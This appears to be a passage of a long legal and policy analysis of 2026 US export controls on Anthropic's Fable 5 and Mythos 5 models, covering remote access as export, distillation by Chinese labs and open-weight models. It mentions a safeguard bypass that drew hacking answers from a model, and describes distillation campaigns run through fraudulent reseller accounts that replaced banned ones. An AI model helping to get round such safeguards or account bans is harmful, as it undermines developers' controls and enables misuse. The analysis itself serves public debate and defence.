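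Anthropic disputed this interpretation of the finding. In its tests, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws in the same material. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. American and British officials, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and no one had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic doubts that any developer can stop every narrow bypass. It argued that if one such bypass were enough to recall a model, leading developers could release almost nothing.

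Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two reasons a government might control a model: it adds to what adversaries can already do, or it simply has a dangerous capability. On the first, Anthropic has much the better case, because keeping the answers obtained through the bypass from China achieves little if a Chinese model can supply them. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing to contradict the results. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce needs to explain its decision, because Kessler told Congress that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis.

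The government's case is stronger if a dangerous capability alone is enough to justify the controls, because the bypass then matters as a warning, whatever it yielded. But that reasoning applies to any model with similar hacking skills, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on Anthropic's competitors (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was fighting the company in court, publicly celebrated the letter. Officials can fairly say that only Anthropic had refused a request to fix a reported weakness. Even so, the company reasonably suspected that it was being punished, though no one has proved that it was.

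A bypass of Fable's safeguards doesn't obviously explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says no one raised the matter. The way the controls ended suggests that public access was the main concern. Mythos 5 came back first, for approved users, and Fable 5 returned only with the new classifier.

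### The letter's two legal grounds

Most export controls start from the control list, which applies to every exporter. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that certain transactions now need a licence, usually because of who might receive the goods or what they might do with them. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments. Kessler said it also doesn't necessarily consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and it had not done so here.

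According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule. Speed and secrecy make sense when an exporter is about to ship a machine to a military supplier, but that reasoning doesn't readily extend to a letter that covers every foreigner. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office released on June 18, called the Anthropic directive "a significant new application of export control authorities".

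One ground for the controls was 15 CFR 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis.

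Canada and Britain aren't on the regulation's list of countries. Commerce could argue that spies don't register under their own names, and that someone in Toronto can resell an account to a buyer in Beijing. That is a real danger with online services, and the regulation does cover diversion. But almost anything useful to a spy could be diverted through a third country. If that possibility is enough for a worldwide ban, the list of countries and the reference to specific exports restrict very little. The letter also didn't explain what military intelligence work the models would support.

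Lutnick also cited 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One example it gives of such a control is informing a person that a licence is required, so the provision is well suited to a letter. It isn't limited to hostile countries.

Its weakness here is procedural. The controls are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but Commerce doesn't appear to have put these two models through that process, and Kessler said the controls on them had no interagency review. A court might excuse that on the ground that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the full procedure. It might equally hold that Congress wanted several departments to agree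 on what counts as an emerging technology before one of them restricted it.

Both grounds also apply only to things that export law controls. The law defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product or software, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't say which product the models were necessary for. The regulatory definition mentions "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone sold a language model.

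Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly option, 0Y521, a temporary category on BIS's control list for items the bureau wants to restrict before it has settled on a permanent entry. The bureau used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. An entry for models above a stated level of hacking ability would have been public and would have applied equally to every developer.

### What the letter could control

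The letter named the two models but did not specify which part of them foreigners must not receive. There are three possibilities, and they would affect very different numbers of people.

| Item under control | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Employees who work directly with them, and anyone to whom the company sends a copy | Customers never receive them |
| Answers containing controlled information | Users whose questions draw out such answers | The letter didn't identify any controlled information |
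| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

Weights are the easiest to fit into the law. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would have affected some of the company's staff but almost none of its users, and would have given Anthropic no reason to shut down Fable 5.

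There is a reasonable case for applying export controls to models' answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law applies to information based on its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. Plans for a missile's guidance system are just as useful to a foreign army from a chatbot as from a stolen document. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no tricks. With the help of an expert on the State Department's arms export rules, it judged that every model produced information those rules would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment. The testers didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show how good the information is.

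On this view, the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who may use it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can't escape it merely by showing that a user tricked the model. Published information is exempt, and a model trained on public text often repeats it. But the model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions to one person doesn't count as publishing them.

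A foreigner can therefore receive a controlled export through a chat window. That would justify blocking particular answers or penalising a company that let them through, but it doesn't by itself justify barring a Canadian from asking for help with a contract. Even many answers about hacking fall outside the rules, since BIS's controls on know-how for intrusion software exempt information exchanged to report or repair a software flaw.

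Rozenshtein explains that to justify a ban on all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Weak filters would also be a reason to cut foreigners off from every leading American model, which is more than Commerce wanted, because all four developers' models gave out controlled information without any bypass in the Law Reform Institute's tests.

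### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

That leaves access itself, which the letter restricted in practice. Suppose a user in London types a question and a server in Virginia returns an answer. Anthropic hasn't sent the model to London, so the exchange counts as an export of the model only if Anthropic "released" the model's technology to the user.

Release is also what makes a deemed export possible. A foreign engineer in California receives one only by learning something about the controlled technology.

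The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable dispute examines a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access, because neither reveals the technology. A visitor who walks past a machine doesn't learn how to build it, and a Fable user sees even less of the model, since its weights, architecture and source code stay hidden.

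BIS's approach to cloud computing leads to the same result. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that providing remote use of software is a service, not an export, provided the customer receives no technology or source code. The industry has relied on these opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. An agency may change its interpretation, but Commerce sent Anthropic a letter based on the opposite interpretation without announcing a change.

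A third difficulty is that the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A company in the United States can therefore give a foreign employee a complete working program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source. If handing over the whole program is not a release, letting someone send it questions over the internet is even less like one. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export, but Anthropic wasn't sending its model abroad in any form.

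The government's best reply is that access could give away the technology gradually through distillation. Commerce could make this argument if a competitor can use enough of a model's answers to reproduce much of what the model can do. Anthropic can hardly dismiss the risk, because it has accused Chinese labs of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering under the object-code exclusion. It argues that if providing a program doesn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, providing access to a model shouldn't count as one just because someone could distil it. The comparison isn't exact, because distillation is a practical way to copy a model's abilities, while rebuilding source code is often not worth the trouble. But a rival that distils a model needs an enormous number of answers,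 and it learns how the model behaves but ends up with different weights. The risk is a good reason to limit bulk use by unknown customers, but not to cut off individual users such as a lawyer in Toronto.

Commerce's theory could also exempt Fable 5 from the controls, because export law exempts software and technology that a company has published. If every answer released Fable 5's technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to the general public since June 9, which resembles publication. Commerce could reply that users had to accept Anthropic's terms and couldn't pass the model on. But they couldn't pass it on because they never received it, which is Anthropic's main argument.

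The letter may still have been lawful, because courts give the executive considerable discretion on national security and the 2018 act delegates broad powers. But the government would have had to persuade a judge that a word it had defined narrowly for a decade covered ordinary use of an online service.

### Why sanctions law fits no better

Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would avoid the argument about release, because the powers it grants extend well beyond exports. The Treasury Department uses it to run sanctions, and Treasury's measures against Russia already restrict some cloud services. A president could also cite Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology.

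The Berman Amendment to IEEPA stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news. A model's answers are mostly text, so they arguably qualify. The government could reply that the Treasury's rules protect only material that already exists, whereas a model writes each answer on request. No court has settled how the amendment applies to AI.

The 2019 order is a poor match too. It was written to address foreign equipment and services coming into the United States, not to bar customers in friendly countries from an American product, and it directs agencies to decide which countries or people are adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The president could declare a new emergency about foreign misuse of AI models, which would resolve the mismatch with the 2019 order but leave the Berman Amendment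 in place.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted to give BIS much of the power that Lutnick later used. It passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's online bill-tracker entry *Remote Access Security Act*. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51–0.

The 2018 act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access as a fourth activity. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The commerce secretary would first have to decide that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about any planned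 regulations.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said existing laws "do not explicitly cover" it. A court would notice that Congress was considering a bill to create a power that Commerce already claimed to have.

The House vote is good evidence that many legislators saw a gap in the law, but weaker evidence of what the 2018 act means. Judges are wary of using a later, unfinished bill to interpret an earlier law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. The House was also thinking mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips. Representative Bill Huizenga described the aim as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". BIS's long-standing position on cloud services counts for more than the vote.

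The bureau's later conduct is consistent with that position. In November 2026 it acted against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips by requiring licences for selling chips to data centres, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports. It did not claim that renting out a chip was itself an export.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's entry shows no Senate vote. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. If it became law, Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its control, but it would no longer need to argue that a typed answer releases the model. The definition would cover a French student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia.

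### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, went to court. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable 5. It is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada.

Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to set the directive aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind while its competitors keep working may never catch up. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational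 materials.

Legion needed arguments of that kind because the 2018 act excludes most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to ask courts to strike down agency actions as arbitrary or badly explained. A challenger must instead show that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted hastily on weak evidence.

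No judge ruled on the controls. Lutnick lifted them a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, Anthropic had some warning, but its customers had none.

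Export controls that last only a short time are difficult to challenge in court. Courts can sometimes hear a case after the harm has ended, if the same party is likely to face the same harm again and it would end too quickly for a ruling. Legion might have tried that argument, since Lutnick's June 26 letter said he could adjust the controls if circumstances changed. But a small company had little reason to keep paying lawyers once it had what it needed. The theory that using a model is an export remains untested in court, and Commerce can rely on it again.

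### Foreign researchers at American labs

Deemed exports matter more to the labs than to their customers, because employees can see the parts of a model that customers can't. Anyone who works directly with the weights may be receiving controlled technology. The law assigns a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and it exempts US citizens and permanent residents. Four researchers at the same lab in San Francisco could therefore have faced different rules:

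| Researcher | Licence under the June 12 letter | Licence under a control on exports to China only |
|---|---|---|
| Born in China, now a US citizen | No | No |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residency | No | No |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Yes |
| Born in China, now a Canadian citizen, on a US work visa | Yes | No |

The letter also barred people on work visas, including Anthropic's British and Indian employees, from using Mythos 5 until June 26 and Fable 5 until June 30. Rozenshtein had warned that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. He thought that over time it would also make it very hard for American labs to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

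Whether the deemed-export rule covers model weights depends on whether the law treats them as technology or as object code. When BIS briefly put weights on the control list in 2025, it classified them as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. But weights are also numbers that a computer runs and no one can read, which makes them rather like object code. If a court treated them as object code, the rule would not stop foreign staff in the United States from handling them, and the government would lose its clearest way to apply export law inside a lab.

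Export rules can apply to a model's answers, even when the researchers using it never open the weights file. Labs use models internally before releasing them, sometimes without the finished safeguards, and those versions may be more capable than the public ones. A foreign engineer who asked one about a radar component could receive controlled information.

Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use for foreign staff. A lab would record what employees ask its internal models, screen the people who have access, restrict entry to sensitive areas and systems, train staff in the rules, and audit the results. RAND recommends several of these measures for protecting weights, so they would also help a lab catch a thief of any nationality. They are much easier to introduce over a year than over a weekend. BIS deleted the control list's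 entry for weights in November 2026, so the list no longer requires a lab to get a licence before a foreign researcher works on them, but another letter could impose that requirement immediately.

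## Copying without stealing weights: distillation and open-weight models

A foreign state that can't steal an American model's weights can still get similar abilities through its companies. They can distil the model, which means training their own on the American model's answers, or download a comparable model that another developer has published. Neither requires a break-in, and the laws officials use to keep weights from foreign states are poorly suited to both.

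### What a copier learns from answers

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. They run the large model on many prompts and train the small one to imitate it. Because they hold the large model's weights, they can see the probability it gave to every possible next word. If at some point in an answer it gave 60 percent to "therefore", 30 percent to "so" and 10 percent to "thus", the small model can learn all three figures from a single run.

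An outside customer usually sees only the word the model chose. To estimate the 10 percent figure with a standard error of one percentage point, the customer would have to ask the same question about 900 times:

0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01² = 900

A student model can generalise from many similar questions, so nobody copies a model word by word. But each answer carries far less information than the weights, so copying still takes a great many answers.

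Copiers collect more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude to score the attempts of a model learning by trial and error. It adds that distillers have a model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for such training. Worked solutions are especially useful because they teach a model more than bare answers do. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

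A developer that copies a model through distillation still needs a capable model of its own to start from and the chips to train it. The copy learns mostly about the subjects the developer asks the original about. It probably won't inherit the original's safeguards, because the developer has little reason to collect refusals. In a memorandum quoted by Asia Times, the White House conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

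Distillation has one advantage over theft for the copier, who can switch to each new model as it comes out instead of keeping a stolen file that never improves. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

### The accusations

DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025 with a cheap model that competed with the leading American ones. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, as O'Brien (2026) recalls in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers in February 2026. Anthropic published its first accusations, with figures, that same month and made a larger one in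 June. Reuters reported the June figures in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, from a letter Anthropic had sent to senators.

| Accused lab | Accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three February labs together |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | As above |
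| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | As above |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs in the February cases allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

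The Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, which is 45 days:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer who uses Claude for work could easily send more than that, so every account could have looked normal. A cap on each customer's use would barely have slowed the campaign. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

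Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It matched technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. Its announcement didn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and has long campaigned for chip controls, which it says distillation undermines. Its account is detailed enough to take seriously, and US officials have since supported the general charge with their own information, including in a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI against six Chinese developers.

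Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In April, China's foreign ministry had called the wider American claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, and its embassy in Washington had said China attached great importance to intellectual property, O'Brien reported. Neither statement addressed the evidence about particular accounts.

### What Washington did about it

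On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the memorandum that accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He promised to share information with American developers, help them develop defenses, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The next day the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published in Just Security by Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, analyzes the memorandum.

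Congress had begun work on penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the labs responsible and the networks that supply them with fake accounts. Officials would publish a list of attackers and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also freeze the attackers' American property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

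Khawam approves of leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because a threat that officials can withdraw gives Chinese labs a reason to stop. But the labs may not believe the threat, and Khawam concedes that the US record on Chinese theft of intellectual property is disappointing.

New legislation matters because current law is a poor fit. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*, and under the government's long-standing view of cloud services, answering a prompt isn't an export. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) adds that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate against coordinated campaigns linked to a state. But it also criticises the bill for defining extraction too broadly, with heavy reliance on breaches of terms of service. Because companies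 write their own terms and can change them at will, such a definition could let a developer partly decide which foreign rivals the government may punish.

Putting a lab on the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, so if a model's answer isn't an export, a listing wouldn't by itself forbid selling the lab access to the model. It would work mainly by cutting off chips and making American companies nervous about dealing with the lab.

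Better detection may achieve more than penalties, but it depends on rival companies sharing information, because an account network that one lab bans can move to another. Khawam says uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such exchanges, and his institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity information. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a July bill on sharing information about these campaigns.

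### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The labs' persistence gives this some support, since they would be unlikely to keep running thousands of fake accounts if they gained nothing from them. Yet Khawam, who favours sanctions, accepts that the public record doesn't show how much any particular lab relies on distillation.

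The quantities suggest a supporting role. If the average exchange in the February cases was 2,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges come to:

(1.6 × 10⁷) × (2 × 10³) = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens

That is about 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion tokens a large model might train on, so distilled answers can't replace the long first stage of training on ordinary text. They can help a good deal in the later, smaller stages that teach skills such as programming and using software tools. Anthropic says the labs concentrated on those skills.

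DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in the February accusation, which is some evidence against the view that copying explains most of the progress. It may have taken more from OpenAI or used better-chosen questions, but a lab that needed Claude's answers to stay competitive would probably have collected more of them.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, within days of Moonshot's July 16, 2026 release of Kimi K3, a very strong model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days before then, from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a lab can make use of a new model in that time, so the accusation is plausible for the last stage of training. Distilling Fable can't explain how Moonshot built the rest of Kimi K3,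 which has 2.8 trillion weights. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more modest claim in a statement of the company's position. He wrote that distillation can't bring China level with the United States but can bring Chinese models "to within a few months of the US frontier". That is easier to defend, although nobody outside the labs can say how large the gap would be without distillation.

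US companies can also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built a product on one of Moonshot's published models, according to O'Brien. Moonshot had made the weights freely available, so Anysphere did not need fake accounts to copy the model.

### Weights that anyone can download

The Export Administration Regulations mostly do not control "published" technology or software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The 2025 control on model weights followed the same rule, in wording that *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes.

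The exemption has a practical reason as well as a constitutional one. Once information is public, a licence requirement burdens honest exporters without keeping the information from anyone else. But BIS wrote the exemption as a regulation and has made exceptions to it. For example, some published encryption software remains under the rules unless its developer has told the government where to find it. BIS could try something similar for weights by requiring notice, or even a licence, before a developer posts them.

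After publication, the developer has no more control over the copies than it would after a theft.

Governments, however, keep some influence over the machines that run the largest models. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

So it takes at least 18 of these chips to load a compressed copy, and more to serve many users. Most people who want a model of that size will rent it from a cloud company, which a government can regulate, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can buy the chips.

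Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". His essay on distillation for Just Security identifies organisations that the law can still reach. He would first put the labs that distil American models on the Entity List, then impose IEEPA sanctions on them and the resellers that supply their accounts. These measures would apply before publication, while a lab is still gathering material for its next model.

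Khawam's institute argues in Just Security that export law covers the technical information in a model's answers. If so, the government could also restrict the answers a company provides when it runs an open-weight model for foreign customers, but not those a foreigner gets by running the model at home, because no one has sent that person anything except a published file.

### A lag of months

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), which adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The gap looked smaller on some other measures. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in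 a popular ranking based on users' preferences, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. But British and American government testers found that month that Kimi K3's hacking skills were significantly below those of other frontier models. A high ranking among users therefore doesn't show that a model is nearly as good at the tasks that worry governments. Labs have released stronger models since, so the July estimate may be out of date.

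Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skills could have been expected between early August and early November, free for anyone to download. Keeping American weights secret therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only months.

That makes theft less valuable, but security still matters. Software makers can fix a lot in six months, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test. A lab's unreleased models may be well ahead of its public ones, and competitors can't distil a model they can't query, so stealing the weights may be the only way to get those abilities. The case for protecting weights is strongest for unreleased models and weaker for a model that has been on sale for six months.

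How much security is worth buying also depends on what the government does about distillation. If officials and companies stop it, Chinese labs may fall further behind, and they would then gain more from stealing model weights.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models well before Kimi K3. In 2025 they considered four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

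- adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List
- a government advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- Commerce Department rules against the models, based on its powers over domestic supply chains

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and Kimi K3's low price was attracting American customers. Officials revived the idea and discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

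There are security reasons to be wary of the models. An essay in Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. But according to the same essay, a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall weights that companies have already downloaded.

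On July 24 Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The letter doesn't mention China. The signers wrote that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They accepted that no one can control weights after release, but thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying.

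The signers had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips used to run open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

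Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban and said that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, regardless of which models American businesses use. The second is that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which legitimate American companies are unlikely to do. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

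Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not about safety. The signers compared open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and repair flaws. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no one can read a trillion weights the way programmers read source code, and a developer that finds a way around its model's safeguards can't repair copies that other people hold. Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but producing a defense takes years.

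The signers had a stronger argument about dependence. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on June 12 under an export control meant to keep the model from foreigners, a company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have lost nothing. The control also gave the Chinese lab Z.ai a selling point for its GLM-5.2 model, which, according to an essay in Lawfare, it released on June 13 with a promise of access without borders.

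Amodei's compulsory tests might restrict open-weight models more than he suggests. If a model with dangerous skills can pass because its safeguards hold, a closed model could pass while an open-weight model with the same skills would fail, since users can remove its safeguards. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research on making them safer, but whoever sets the pass mark would decide much of that question beforehand. He also admits that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a version that the United States could start alone, by making access to the American market depend on passing.

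The administration ended up closer to the position of the letter's signers. In July, Kratsios defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation but called covert, large-scale copying unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for the worst offenders. The *Times* reported that officials turned to making American models more competitive after protests from Silicon Valley. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the voluntary review framework the White House completed in August states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

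### Would a licence to publish weights be constitutional?

A law requiring developers to get permission before they post weights would raise a First Amendment question that no court has answered. American courts are especially reluctant to uphold prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing before a court has found that they did anything wrong. Whether that reluctance would extend to a rule about weights depends on whether publishing them is speech.

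The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the ruling isn't binding. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

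An essay in Lawfare uses the encryption cases to argue that weights are not speech, because people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transferring dangerous weights targets what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

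Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are made from human expression and are models of it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court's statement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech gives this view some support.

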